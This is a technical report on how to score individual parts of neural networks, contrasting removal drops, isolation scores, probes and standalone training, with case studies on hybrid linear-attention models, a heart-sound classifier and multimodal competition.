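# Measuring what a component of a neural network can do on its own

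## Components, and five different things a score can mean

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program does well on examples. Developers usually judge the finished network by a single figure, such as the share of test images it labels correctly. Measuring a component means finding a comparable figure for one part of the network, such as a neuron, a layer or one of several parallel branches. Engineers use these figures to decide which parts they can cut to make a model smaller and cheaper to run. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs, use them to find the parts that carry out a given task.

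A component can have more than one such score, and the scores can disagree completely. One component may do a task almost perfectly by itself, yet removing it barely lowers the network's accuracy. Another may do no better than chance by itself, yet the network drops to chance without it. Either case can arise with just two components and four accuracies.

### The parts of a network

In this report, a component is any part of a network whose output an experimenter can overwrite while the network runs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) treats a model as a graph in which nodes compute values and edges carry them to other nodes. To test a node or an edge, the experimenter overwrites its value, runs the model again and compares the new output with the old one. A node can be any size, such as a single neuron or half the network.

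A layer is one stage of the computation. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, layers of two types alternate. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one position in the text to another. An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) passes the vector at each position through a bank of neurons, without using the other positions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described what connects these parts as a residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to:

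stream after layer L = input embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer L

The stream does no processing of its own. Because it is a sum, heads are easy to treat as separate components. The usual formula for an attention layer stacks the results of all its heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding the products. An experimenter can therefore delete one head's term without affecting the other heads in the same layer. Later layers read from the sum, so their input changes.

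Some networks also have parallel branches, which are sub-networks whose outputs the network combines. For example, the language model Mixtral 8x7B has eight branches, called experts, in each of its 32 layers, and a small routing network picks two of them for each piece of text.

The two main types of score are accuracy and loss. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Loss is a penalty that gets smaller as the network gives more probability to the right answer. Suppose two networks answer every yes-or-no question correctly, one with probability 0.55 on the right answer and the other with 0.95. Both have an accuracy of 100%, but their losses (on the usual logarithmic scale) are about 0.60 and 0.05. A component can therefore affect the loss a good deal without changing the accuracy.

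### Lesions and ablations

Neuroscientists have long damaged neural tissue in a controlled way to see which abilities suffer, and overwriting part of an artificial network applies the same idea. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments that destroyed a class of neurons in the visual cortex of cats and revealed their role in the development of ocular dominance, the tendency of cortical cells to respond more to one eye than to the other. Artificial networks are much easier to work on. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) points out that silencing a single neuron in a living brain is technically difficult, while in an artificial network one can silence any neuron and record the response of every other.

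*Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken et al., 2025) credits Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, with bringing the word "ablation" to technical systems. Newell used it in a mid-1970s tutorial on speech-understanding programs, which engineers assembled from separate modules of knowledge. He thought that even people who had designed every module often couldn't tell how much each one contributed until they removed it. The method requires the system to keep working, if less well, without the missing part, because a program that crashes gives no measurement. Neural networks meet this condition with almost no special design, because they add together the outputs of their components and can still compute the sum when one is missing.

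### Five quantities

Take a trained network and one component in it. At least five numbers could pass for "how good this component is".

| Quantity | What the experimenter does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Connected score | Records loss or accuracy while the component works together with the rest | How well do the parts do jointly? |
| Removal drop | Ablates this component only and records the performance lost | How far does the network need it? |
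| Isolation score | Ablates everything except this component and records the performance left | Does it suffice as wired? |
| Auxiliary-head score | Trains a small extra classifier on the component's output | What can a simple classifier extract from that output? |
| Trained-alone reference | Trains the same component from scratch without the others | How well could it have learned the task by itself? |

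People usually want to know a component's standalone capability, which is how well a task can be done using only what the component computes from its own inputs. No score in the table measures exactly this. An isolation score comes close, but it passes the component's output through weights that were trained as part of a complete network. An auxiliary head replaces those weights with new ones, which may perform part of the task themselves. The trained-alone reference measures a component with the same design but different weights.

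The first three rows all come from one function. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, treat the units of a trained network as players in a cooperative game, and let the value of a set of players be the network's performance with only those units intact. Write v(S) for the performance when only the set S of components is active. Then:

- connected score = v(all)
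- removal drop of i = v(all) − v(all without i)
- isolation score of i = v(i alone)
- isolation gain of i = v(i alone) − v(none)

If the score is a loss, v is its negative, so higher is still better. The isolation gain is new here. It is needed because a network with every component ablated can still have a nonzero score. On a balanced yes-or-no task, that network gets 50% by guessing, so a component that scores 50% in isolation has added nothing. *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2024) uses the same difference for a neuron that joins an empty set, but it counts the empty set as zero, which makes the gain equal to the score, whereas the two differ when the scores are accuracies.

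Removal drop and isolation gain are both what Dixit and colleagues call marginal contributions, v(S with i) − v(S), where S contains every other component for the removal drop and is empty for the isolation gain. Shapley values average over all the sets in between. v(S) is defined only once the experimenter chooses what replaces the ablated outputs, such as zeros or an average.

An auxiliary-head score and a trained-alone reference are not values of v for any S, because an auxiliary head adds weights that the network never had, and training the component alone changes its weights.

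### Two tables

Let A and B be parallel branches of a network that answers a balanced yes-or-no question. In the first network, the branches are largely redundant, meaning each has learned to do the task without the other.

| Active components | None | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 50 | 90 | 88 | 92 |

Removing A lowers the accuracy from 92 to 88, a drop of 4 points, and removing B lowers it by 2 points. A alone raises the accuracy from 50, the guessing level, to 90, an isolation gain of 40 points, and B alone gains 38. The two removal drops add up to 6 of the 42 points the pair gains over guessing, so someone who measured only those drops would report two nearly useless components.

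The second network solves an exclusive-or task, in which the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two input bits is 1. Branch A carries the first bit and branch B carries the second.

| Active components | None | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Removing A now lowers accuracy by 50 points, to the level of guessing. A alone gains 0 points over guessing, because knowing one bit doesn't help predict whether the two bits differ.

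Why can the two measures come apart so far? The removal drop of A is v(A and B) − v(B alone). The isolation gain of A is v(A alone) − v(none). They have no term in common, so measuring one of them more carefully cannot reveal the other. Subtract the gain from the drop and what remains is

v(A and B) − v(A alone) − v(B alone) + v(none)

This is the interaction between the branches. It is −36 in the redundant network and +50 in the exclusive-or network, and starting from B gives the same values. A removal drop can replace an isolation gain only when the interaction is zero, which means that the contributions of the two branches add up.

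The other quantities can also diverge in the exclusive-or network. An auxiliary head on A would score 50% if we trained it to predict the answer, and 100% if we trained it to predict the first bit. The trained-alone reference depends on A's inputs. If A receives only the first bit, training cannot get it past 50%. If it receives both bits and is large enough, it may well reach 100%, although it carried only the first bit in the joint network.

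The choice between loss and accuracy can matter too. Suppose the task is instead "are both bits 1?", with all four combinations equally common. Always answering "no" is right 75% of the time. Knowing the first bit does not improve on that, because the answer is certainly "no" if the bit is 0 and a toss-up if it is 1. A alone therefore gains nothing in accuracy, but the best achievable loss falls from about 0.56 to about 0.35. A component with zero isolation gain in accuracy may still carry useful information.

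### The same contrast in practice

Interpretability researchers often encounter this contrast in activation patching. The experimenter runs a model on a "clean" input, which produces the right answer, and a "corrupted" input, which does not, then copies one component's output from one run into the other. Copying a corrupted output into the clean run is called noising, and its effect resembles the removal drop. Denoising copies a clean output into the corrupted run and is closer to the isolation gain, because the other components carry the wrong information.

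*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes two small circuits in which a component C combines A and B. If C needs both (an AND gate), noising either one changes the output, while denoising either one alone does nothing. If C needs only one (an OR gate), the results are reversed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) concludes more generally that denoising can find components that are sufficient but, because of redundancy, not necessary. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models (models that score candidate answers by how much people would prefer them), recommends noising to learn "which components must be intact" and denoising to learn "which components alone flip the call".

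Picking the wrong direction can make a search miss part of a circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) considers a greedy search that denoises the inputs of an AND gate one after another. Restoring the first input doesn't change the output, so the search discards that input as irrelevant but leaves it restored. Restoring the second input then recovers the output. The search reports only the second input, so its result depends on the order in which it tests them.

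Trained networks give less tidy results than logic gates. Meyes and colleagues removed single units from a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. In its first hidden layer of 20 units, removing one unit lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and removing another lowered it by 44.5. Removing two units together lowered accuracy by more than the sum of the two single drops. Redundancy produces this pattern. In the first table above, removing both branches causes a 42-point drop, while the single drops add up to 6. Removing a unit can also improve performance on part of a task. One removal lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but made the network better at recognising one of the ten digits.

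The two measures can agree. In Mixtral, Dixit and colleagues found one expert whose removal lowered average accuracy by 16% from a baseline of 87.8%, while removing the seven other experts in its layer made no significant difference. That expert seems both necessary and, within its layer, close to sufficient. But the other 31 layers kept running, so the experiment isolated the expert only within its layer and did not measure v(i alone) for the whole network.

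A score can also measure what a component responds to. A neuron can carry clear information about a class without the network depending on that neuron. Barrett and colleagues review experiments on image classifiers that found little relationship between a neuron's class selectivity (how strongly it favours one type of image) and the accuracy lost when it was removed. Later work looked at the worst-hit class instead of overall accuracy and found a weak correlation, about 0.22 in magnitude.

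### Ablating a network or retraining a design

"Ablation study" has a second meaning, which is probably the more common one in machine-learning papers. Designers leave a part out before training, train the reduced design, and compare it with the full one. Hütten and colleagues distinguish this from ablating a trained network, and their work on DETR, a transformer that locates objects in images, shows how much the difference matters.

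DETR has an encoder, which processes the image's features, and a decoder, which turns them into labelled boxes. When its designers trained a version with no encoder blocks, a standard detection score fell by only 3.9 points. From this and similar results, Hütten and colleagues predicted that the encoder's attention layers would be the least sensitive of the main parts they ablated. But in a trained DETR, those layers turned out to be the most sensitive. Zeroing a random half of their attention weights lowered a measure of how well predicted boxes match the true ones by 39 points, compared with 26 points for the part of the decoder that reads from the encoder.

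The 3.9 and the 39 are on different scales, so their ratio is meaningless. The reversal in the ranking is harder to dismiss. A natural explanation is that a network trained without an encoder learns another way to do the job, whereas a network trained with one comes to depend on it for most of the job. Retraining after ablation can have a similar effect. Meyes and colleagues retrained a large image classifier after ablation and recovered most of the lost accuracy, even when the damage to one layer was severe.

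Training a design without component i gives evidence about what the other components can learn to do in its absence. This differs from the removal drop of i, which is measured on a network that learned to work with i, and from the trained-alone reference, in which i is the only component left.

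## Why scores recorded in the connected network mislead

A score recorded in the connected network measures the whole network, and very different parts can produce the same score. The first row below is the redundant network from the earlier example, and two quite different pairs of branches reach the same 92%.

| Accuracy (%) | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant branches | 90 | 88 | 92 |
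| Contributions that add up | 71 | 71 | 92 |
| B idle | 92 | 50 | 92 |

The last column alone gives no reason to treat B differently in the three networks. Removing B may not distinguish the redundant branch from the idle one either, because the resulting drops differ by only 2 points, which variation between training runs could hide.

The idle branch, B, may be guessing because its input contains no useful information, or because training never got B to use that input. Joint training, in which all branches learn from a single loss, can leave a branch untrained even when its design is capable, because the branches share an error signal.

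### One error signal for two branches

Let branch A output a number a, called a logit, and let branch B output b. The network adds them and turns the sum into a probability p that the answer is "yes":

z = a + b,  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Write y = 1 if the right answer is "yes" and y = 0 if it is "no". The slope of the usual logarithmic loss L is then

dL/dz = p − y

Raising a by a small amount raises z by the same amount, and so does raising b. Both branches therefore receive the same signal:

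dL/da = dL/db = p − y

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in B in proportion to (p − y) times that weight's effect on b. The first factor depends only on the sum, not on how good b would be as an answer by itself.

Suppose the right answer is "yes" and both branches start at 0, so p is 0.5 and the signal has size 0.5. If A learns quickly and reaches a = 4 while b is still near 0, p rises to 0.982 and the signal shrinks about 28-fold, to about 0.018. The signal is already down to 0.27 at a = 1 and 0.12 at a = 2. B therefore almost stops learning in the joint network before it has learned anything. A copy of B trained by itself would still receive the full 0.5, because its own logit is still 0.

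The argument does not depend on the details of the example. If the network has one logit per class, z is the margin between the two logits and the numbers are the same. *Detached and Interactive Multimodal Learning* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) derives the signal at the correct class for any number of classes. It is the predicted probability minus 1, which is close to zero once one branch does well. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) does the same for squared error, where a text branch and an image branch both receive the prediction minus the target. The text carries a cleaner signal, so the text branch removes most of the error early and leaves little for the image branch. Many networks concatenate the features of their branches instead of adding logits. This is equivalent if a linear classifier follows, because the classifier computes one sum over A's features and another over B's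 and adds the two.

Information theory leads to the same conclusion. The information that two sets of features carry about the label splits into two terms:

I(y; A, B) = I(y; A) + I(y; B given A)

*Multimodal Classification via Total Correlation Maximization* (2026) considers the extreme case in which an audio encoder (the branch that turns sound into features) has already fitted the labels. The visual encoder then only has to supply what the audio features lack, which may be nothing, no matter how well the label could be predicted from the images alone.

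The signal shrinks only on examples that A gets right. Where A is confidently wrong, the signal is close to 1, and B can still learn from those examples if its input helps with them. A redundant branch therefore loses much more of its training signal than a complementary one. The factor of 28 is for plain gradient descent. Adam, a common optimiser, divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, which offsets a steady shrinkage. Even with Adam, the direction of B's updates comes mostly from the examples that A has not yet solved.

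### Converted language models with an idle attention path

One clear example of a path that does almost nothing comes from a language model. In an ordinary transformer, softmax attention compares each token (a piece of text) with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention replaces these comparisons with a running summary of fixed size, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length. Training a linear model from scratch takes a lot of computation, so several methods convert an existing transformer instead. One of them, LoLCATs, produces a hybrid that applies softmax attention to a sliding window of recent tokens and linear attention to the text before the window, then adds the two outputs.

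Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, converted two models this way, with a window of 64 tokens and equal fixed weights on the two paths. They also used a Llama 3.1 model that the LoLCATs developers had converted and published. Then they set the output of one or both paths to zero and ran six standard multiple-choice benchmarks. Guessing would score about 33% on average.

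| Average accuracy (%) | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B (published conversion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.3 | 71.3 | 73.0 |
| Hybrid, both paths | 65.5 | 67.6 | 71.1 |
| Sliding window only | 65.6 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Linear attention only | 34.8 | 33.6 | 34.0 |
| No attention | 34.4 | 34.2 | 33.9 |

The hybrids keep about 95% or more of the original accuracy, which makes linear attention look more successful than it is. In two of the three models, switching linear attention off slightly raises the average. Linear attention alone scores within half a point of having no attention at all. Llama 3 is a partial exception, since it loses 1.5 points without the linear path, mostly on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a passage.

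The benchmarks probably contribute to this result. In the hybrids that Benfeghoul and colleagues built, linear attention processes only the text outside the window, so it has no input when a question is shorter than 64 tokens. Several of their later models get exactly the same score with and without linear attention on WinoGrande, a benchmark of short sentences. If removing linear attention lowers scores on short questions only slightly, we still learn little about its effect on long documents, which are the reason for using it.

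The models' bypassing of the linear path can be explained by the first stage of conversion, in which the new attention learns to imitate the old. LoLCATs minimises the squared error between the original attention's output and the hybrid's combined output, so the two paths again share an error signal. The sliding window has a large advantage from the start because it uses the softmax attention that the model already had, while the linear path has new weights to learn. Benfeghoul and colleagues tested this explanation by changing only the training objective and then running Mistral with linear attention alone. The hybrid objective gave 35.4%, barely above the 34.4% for no attention. Training the linear path to match the original output by itself gave 47.2%, and training it to match the original attention weights gave 46.9%.

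That is good evidence in Mistral's case. The two Llama models provide weaker evidence because linear attention alone remained poor under every objective, reaching at most 38.2%, for Llama 3. Benfeghoul and colleagues therefore call the hybrid objective the likely cause.

The simplest of three tested remedies trains the linear path alone and adds the sliding window only at inference. HedgeCATs also starts by training the linear path alone, but then briefly fine-tunes both paths together. Scheduled Sliding-window Dropout (SSD) switches the window off at random during fine-tuning, 90% of the time in the first pass through the data, then 75%, then 50%.

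| Accuracy (%), both paths / window only | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Window added after training | 66.0 / 61.7 | 67.9 / 61.8 |
| HedgeCATs, one pass | 65.9 / 65.1 | 69.0 / 66.0 |
| SSD, five passes | 66.3 / 64.0 | 68.6 / 64.7 |

The gap within each cell is the removal drop of the linear path, which is now positive in every cell. It is smallest for HedgeCATs, and further joint fine-tuning shrinks it, from 3.0 to 1.7 points for Llama 3 after five passes, as we would expect if the shared signal keeps pushing the model to rely on the window. SSD is also sensitive to its settings. Mistral scored 61.4% with a variant that gradually widened the window, well below the original hybrid.

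The remedies mainly get the linear path to contribute, and they improve overall accuracy only slightly. Benfeghoul and colleagues conclude that hybrids dominated by the sliding window consistently do worse than theirs, but on Mistral and Llama 3 the versions in the table are ahead by less than 1.5 points. On Llama 3.1 the published conversion scored 71.1%, while adding the window after training gave less than 69%, although the two results come from different code.

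A component can contribute to the connected network's score and still do little on its own. In the Llama 3 model that receives its window after training, removing linear attention and keeping the window lowers the score by 6.1 points, but linear attention without the window scores 34.6%, barely above the 34.2% for no attention.

Not all hybrids have idle paths. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) examines two small models trained as hybrids from the beginning. The closer comparison is Falcon-H1-0.5B, in which every block adds the outputs of an attention path and a state-space path (another mechanism whose compute grows in proportion to input length). Removing either path cut accuracy on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test, from 57% to about 23%, roughly chance.

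Both accuracy results were at the floor, so they could not show which path mattered more. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose from 5.6 to 17.7 without attention and to 295 without the state-space path. The state-space path, the newer mechanism, was therefore more important for prediction, the reverse of what happened in the converted models, probably because neither path had a head start. However, removing the same number of paths at random lowered average benchmark accuracy just as much, so part of the damage comes from how much Borobia and colleagues removed.

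### A heart-sound classifier with an unused branch

The converted models started with one path already trained. In a heart-sound classifier, both branches started from random weights, and one still went unused. In *Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier*, Khan, Islam and Iqbal (2026) rebuilt AudioFuse, a model that labels recordings as normal or abnormal. One branch, a small convolutional network, receives the sound wave. The other, a transformer, receives a spectrogram, which is an image of the sound's energy at each frequency over time. A small classifier called the fusion head combines their features. The spectrogram branch holds 72.1% of the network's 2.59 million weights.

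Khan and colleagues measure performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random abnormal recording above a random normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5. They diagnose branch collapse only if a branch meets all three conditions below. The results are averages over ten training runs on PhysioNet/CinC 2016, a public collection of heart sounds.

| Test | Condition for collapse | Spectrogram branch |
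|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Zeroing the branch's input changes the joint AUC by less than 0.01, and by less than the spread between training runs | Change of 0.0008 |
| Probe | A linear probe on its features scores at most 0.04 above the same probe on an untrained copy | 0.7995 against 0.7903 |
| Standalone | The same design, trained alone, reaches at least 0.80 | 0.9360 |

The deletion test shows that the joint network does not use the spectrogram branch. The opposite deletion confirms this, since zeroing the waveform input leaves an AUC of 0.5056. The network never received an all-zero spectrogram in training, so Khan and colleagues also substituted average features and features from other recordings, and the spectrogram branch stayed near chance. On recordings held out for a final test, the joint network scored 0.9412 and a waveform branch trained by itself scored 0.9409, so the spectrogram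 branch, with nearly three quarters of the weights, improved the score by only 0.0003.

None of this shows that the branch learned nothing, as Khan and colleagues note. A branch can develop useful features that the fusion head gives little weight, and deleting such a branch would also leave performance unchanged. The probe test can detect some of these cases because it discards the fusion head and fits a new linear classifier to the frozen features. Here the branch's probe score was 0.0092 higher than the untrained copy's, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0139 to 0.0324. Training the same design alone raised the probe score by 0.1261.

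The evidence suggests that joint training did little for the features, but it can't rule out some learning. The confidence interval includes a small gain, and a linear probe can detect only information that a weighted sum of the features can extract. The comparison with an untrained copy is essential, because a probe score of 0.80 looks respectable on its own, but random weights already give 0.79.

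The standalone test rules out the possibility that the spectrogram is uninformative or the design too weak to use it. Khan and colleagues had trained the standalone branch with a different recipe, so they retrained the joint network with that recipe too. The gap between the branch alone and inside the joint network barely changed, from 0.4349 to 0.4304.

One branch thus scores 0.51 through the fusion head and 0.80 through a new linear probe, while its design scores 0.94 when trained without competition. These differences cannot be inferred from the joint AUC of 0.94.

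The spectrogram branch's own AUC never exceeded 0.696 at any point in any run, so the branch did not collapse after first learning the task. In the first two passes through the data, the waveform branch's weights changed 8.3 times as much as the spectrogram branch's, relative to their size. Both observations fit the account in which a fast branch uses up the shared error signal, but they do not prove it, because two different architectures may naturally change at different rates. Khan and colleagues had also predicted that the waveform branch would lead on at least 90% of the first pass's training steps, but it led on only 82%.

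Taking away the head start is a better test of the account. Khan and colleagues did this by starting the joint network from separately trained branches. They also varied two other parts of the remedy, a temporary freeze of the branches and a lower learning rate. The separately trained weights alone produced 91% of the full remedy's effect, and they raised the AUC of the spectrogram branch inside the joint network from 0.50 to 0.90. Freezing a branch with random weights did not help, and OGM-GE, which weakens the gradients of the dominant branch, raised the score only from 0.5475 to 0.6076.

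While the spectrogram branch rose from chance to 0.90, the joint score rose from 0.939 to 0.948. An engineer who watched only the joint score would see a minor improvement and not know that most of the network had started working. Even with the full recipe, Khan and colleagues could not show that the restored network beats a simple average of two separately trained branches.

To test whether the transformer simply learns more slowly whatever its input, Khan and colleagues planted an artificial clue to the label in one view and then in the other. In a second dataset, of breathing sounds, the branch without the clue was always the weaker one. On the heart sounds, a spectrogram clue with an AUC of 0.825 left the waveform branch dominant, while clues with AUCs of 0.966 and 0.995 reversed the order in every run. Without a clue, the network reached 0.943, so a clue seems to reverse the order only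 when it is stronger than the real signal. Each condition had only three runs, but they all indicate that the unused branch is the one with the weaker signal, whichever architecture it has.

The diagnosis did not carry over to other data. On the breathing sounds, neither branch could do much better alone than conventional audio features, so neither could pass the standalone test. On CirCor, another collection of heart sounds, the spectrogram branch trained alone beat the conventional baseline by 0.0477. Khan and colleagues had required 0.05 in advance, so they rightly withheld the diagnosis. Still, the branch scored 0.5638 inside the joint network and 0.7169 alone, which looks like a milder form of the same problem.

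The evidence for full collapse therefore comes from only one architecture and one dataset. The original AudioFuse work reported a joint AUC of 0.8608, compared with 0.8066 and 0.8223 for the separate branches, but the rebuilt model shows no such benefit from fusion. Khan and colleagues split the data differently and cannot say why the results differ.

### The theory of modality competition

Researchers noticed the underlying problem in networks that combine different kinds of input, or modalities, such as images and text. Wang and colleagues reported in 2020 that the best network trained on a single modality can outperform a network trained jointly on all of them. This is odd because the joint network could in principle give the extra inputs no weight and do equally well.

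The damage is easier to see in the individual encoders. Fan and colleagues compared jointly trained encoders with separately trained ones on three collections of video clips. In one of these, UCF101, the inputs are still images and optical flow, which records motion between frames.

| Dataset | One encoder: alone → after joint training | Other encoder: alone → after joint training | Joint network | Average of separately trained networks |
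|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | Audio: 65.6 → 62.0 | Visual: 78.5 → 38.6 | 70.8 | 82.7 |
| AVE | Audio: 66.4 → 63.9 | Visual: 46.0 → 24.6 | 69.7 | 69.4 |
| UCF101 | Flow: 55.1 → 33.8 | Image: 43.0 → 37.5 | 51.9 | 64.4 |

All six encoders are worse after joint training. In CREMA-D, the visual encoder is better than the other encoder when each is trained alone, but much worse than it after joint training. In AVE, the joint network does as well as the average of two separately trained ones, although its visual encoder has lost nearly half its accuracy. Comparing those two overall scores would not reveal this loss.

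Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Modality Competition* and proved that it occurs in a simplified setting. Each example has two modalities, and each class has a distinct feature in each modality. The correct class's feature is usually strong, but in a small fraction μ₁ of examples it is too weak to identify in modality 1, and in a fraction μ₂ it is too weak in modality 2. Each encoder has one layer, and the network adds the encoders' outputs.

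A network that trains on modality 1 alone learns all its features, and its error on new examples is about μ₁, the unavoidable minimum. Joint training also reaches zero error on the training data. But for each class, the network typically learns the feature from only one of the modalities. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that modality 1 or modality 2 wins, and they add up to about 1, then

joint error ≈ p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂

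The joint network's error is a weighted average of the two single-modality errors, so it cannot be meaningfully lower than the smaller one. If μ₁ = 2%, μ₂ = 10%, and modality 1 wins 70% of the time, the joint network's error is 4.4%, more than double the 2% that modality 1 would achieve alone.

The proof follows the overlap Γ between a class's feature and the neuron that matches it best. Neurons in this model respond very weakly to small inputs, in proportion to a power q of at least 3. Early in training, each step therefore changes the overlap roughly as follows, where η is the learning rate and A depends on the strength of the feature:

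new Γ ≈ Γ + η · A · Γ^(q−1)

For q = 3, growth is proportional to the square of Γ, so whichever modality is ahead increases its lead. Suppose A is the same for both and the overlaps start at 0.012 and 0.010. By the time the larger one reaches 1, the smaller has reached only about 0.057. After that the loss falls and the error signal shared by both modalities fades, so the weaker feature stays near its starting level until training has almost converged.

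Random starting weights set the initial overlaps, so in this theory the modality with the weaker signal always has some chance of dominating. In the PhysioNet classifier, the waveform branch dominated in every run, which suggests that signal strength matters more than the starting weights when the difference in strength is large.

Huang and colleagues prove that a losing encoder can have an error of at least 1/K on a problem with K classes. They call this almost random guessing, which overstates the result, because random guessing gives an error of 1 − 1/K. An encoder that failed completely on one class and classified the rest correctly would have an error of 1/K. The bound is still far above the tiny error of the same encoder trained alone, which is enough for the argument, but it does not establish the near-total failure seen in the heart-sound classifier.

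Their experiment on classifying items from images and text also shows failures on individual classes. With encoders trained jointly and then frozen, image accuracy dropped to zero on some classes that a network trained only on images had partly learned.

### What later work confirms and disputes

Work from 2025 and 2026 broadly confirms that one modality can dominate. In *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos (2026) trained networks to judge opinions from text, audio and video. In a representative run, the joint loss closely followed the text-only loss, while the audio and video losses hardly fell. *SiMO* (2026) reports that a jointly trained object detector performed worse than LiDAR (distance measurement with laser pulses) alone, its best single input. It argues that competition between modalities is "largely inevitable" in ordinary joint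 training because three-dimensional structure is much easier to extract from LiDAR than from camera images.

Joint training does not always leave one branch useless. Both paths of Falcon-H1 matter after ordinary joint training, and on AVE the joint network did better than either encoder trained alone. Unequal learning speeds are probably very common, but whether they lead to collapse seems to depend on how large the faster branch's head start is and how much the slower branch could add.

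Researchers disagree more about how to correct the imbalance between modalities. Many methods try to do so by weakening the gradients of the dominant modality or giving the others more weight in the loss. Kaffeza and colleagues tested several of them on two datasets and found no reliable advantage over plain joint training. With text and video on the smaller dataset, plain training reached 74.4% and the balancing methods ranged from 73.5% to 75.5%. With audio and video, all the balancing methods scored below plain training, by 1.2 to 7.6 points.

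They argue that "loss is not utility", because these methods estimate a modality's importance from how well it fits the training data rather than how much it helps with new examples. Timing may matter too. They cite theoretical work in which Zhang and colleagues conclude that early in joint training the network relies on one modality, which leaves a lasting bias that adjusting gradients cannot fully correct.

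Changing the starting weights has worked better. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) extends the analysis of Huang and colleagues to encoders that are first trained separately, and argues that suitable starting weights prevent the encoders from competing. The heart-sound experiment supports this, since starting weights accounted for most of the effect there. In the sentiment study, pretraining each encoder gave the best results whenever the inputs included text, although it beat plain joint training by only about 0.2 to 1.4 points. With audio and video alone, it did no better than joint training on one dataset and 3.5 points worse on the other.

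Some researchers reject balance as a goal. *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning* (2025) considers a prediction that is a weighted average of two branch outputs. If their errors are independent, the average varies least when each weight is inversely proportional to its branch's variance. Branches with variances of 1 and 4 should therefore get weights of 0.8 and 0.2. *BalanceBenchmark* (2025) found that, in practice, reducing a severe imbalance improved performance at first, but further balancing brought no more gains.

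A branch may contribute little because its input is noisy and a small weight is appropriate, or because another branch learned faster and left it untrained. Its score in the connected network and the drop in performance when it is removed can be the same in both cases. Training the branch alone can distinguish them, since only the untrained branch should improve a great deal.

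## Removing a component: what to put in its place

Measuring the removal drop usually takes less compute than training a branch alone, because it requires only another pass through the test data with the finished network, not a new training run. But the layers after the removed component still need a vector of numbers as input, and whatever vector the experimenter supplies will itself affect their output.

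Write A(x) for the component's normal output on input x, and M(x, a) for the network's output on x when the value a overwrites the component's output. Every method of removal is a choice of a. A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a component outputs 7 when the right answer is "yes" and 5 when it is "no", with both answers equally common, and the later layers compute the logit

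z = 4 × (component's output − 6)

The intact network has z = 4 or z = −4 and is always right. The component is the network's only source of information about the answer. Without that information, the best possible prediction gives each answer a probability of 0.5, with an accuracy of 50% and a loss of 0.69.

| Replacement | Value of a | Accuracy (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A(x) | 100 | 0.02 |
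| Zero | 0 | 50 | 12.0 |
| Mean | average of A over the dataset, here 6 | 50 | 0.69 |
| Resampled | A(x′), where x′ is a random input | 50 | 2.02 |
| Counterfactual | A(x̃), where x̃ is a matched input with the opposite answer | 0 | 4.02 |
| Noise | A(x) + random noise with standard deviation 1 | 84 | 0.43 |
| Optimal constant | the constant with the lowest average loss, here 6 | 50 | 0.69 |

Replacing the component's output with zero, the mean, a resampled value or the optimal constant deletes everything it carried about the answer, but the resulting losses range from 0.69 to 12. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain such differences by separating deletion, which removes information about the current input, from spoofing, which adds false information. Zero ablation gives our network z = −24 for every input, which means a probability of almost 1 that the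 answer is "no". Deletion adds about 0.67 to the loss, and spoofing adds the other 11.3. Accuracy is 50% with all four replacements, so it does not reveal the difference.

Spoofing can take two forms. The false value may belong to another input, x′, so the network processes x as if it were x′. Or the false value may conflict with the information in the other components' outputs and put the later layers in a state that never arose in training.

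### From zeros to noise

Zero ablation, a = 0, deletes the most, because it removes both what varies with the input and any constant that the component adds to every input, such as the 6 in our example. The later layers may have adjusted to that constant, in which case zero is an unusual value for them. Li and Janson argue that zero does mean "no information" in a network trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and that zero ablation then measures deletion fairly well. But dropout also encourages redundancy in the network, which makes each removal drop smaller. In their zero ablations, Li and Janson leave the first position of the text unchanged, because it always holds the same padding token and attention heads often read from it when nothing else in the text is relevant.

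Mean ablation sets a to the average of A(x) over a dataset, which keeps the constant part of the output. What counts as constant depends on the dataset. For example, an attention head might signal "the next word is a name" on every prompt of a task whose answer is always a name. The average over that task's prompts contains the signal, so replacing the head's output with it doesn't hurt performance. The average over general text mostly lacks the signal, so the same head looks important. Both results are valid, but a reader needs to know which dataset the experimenter averaged over.

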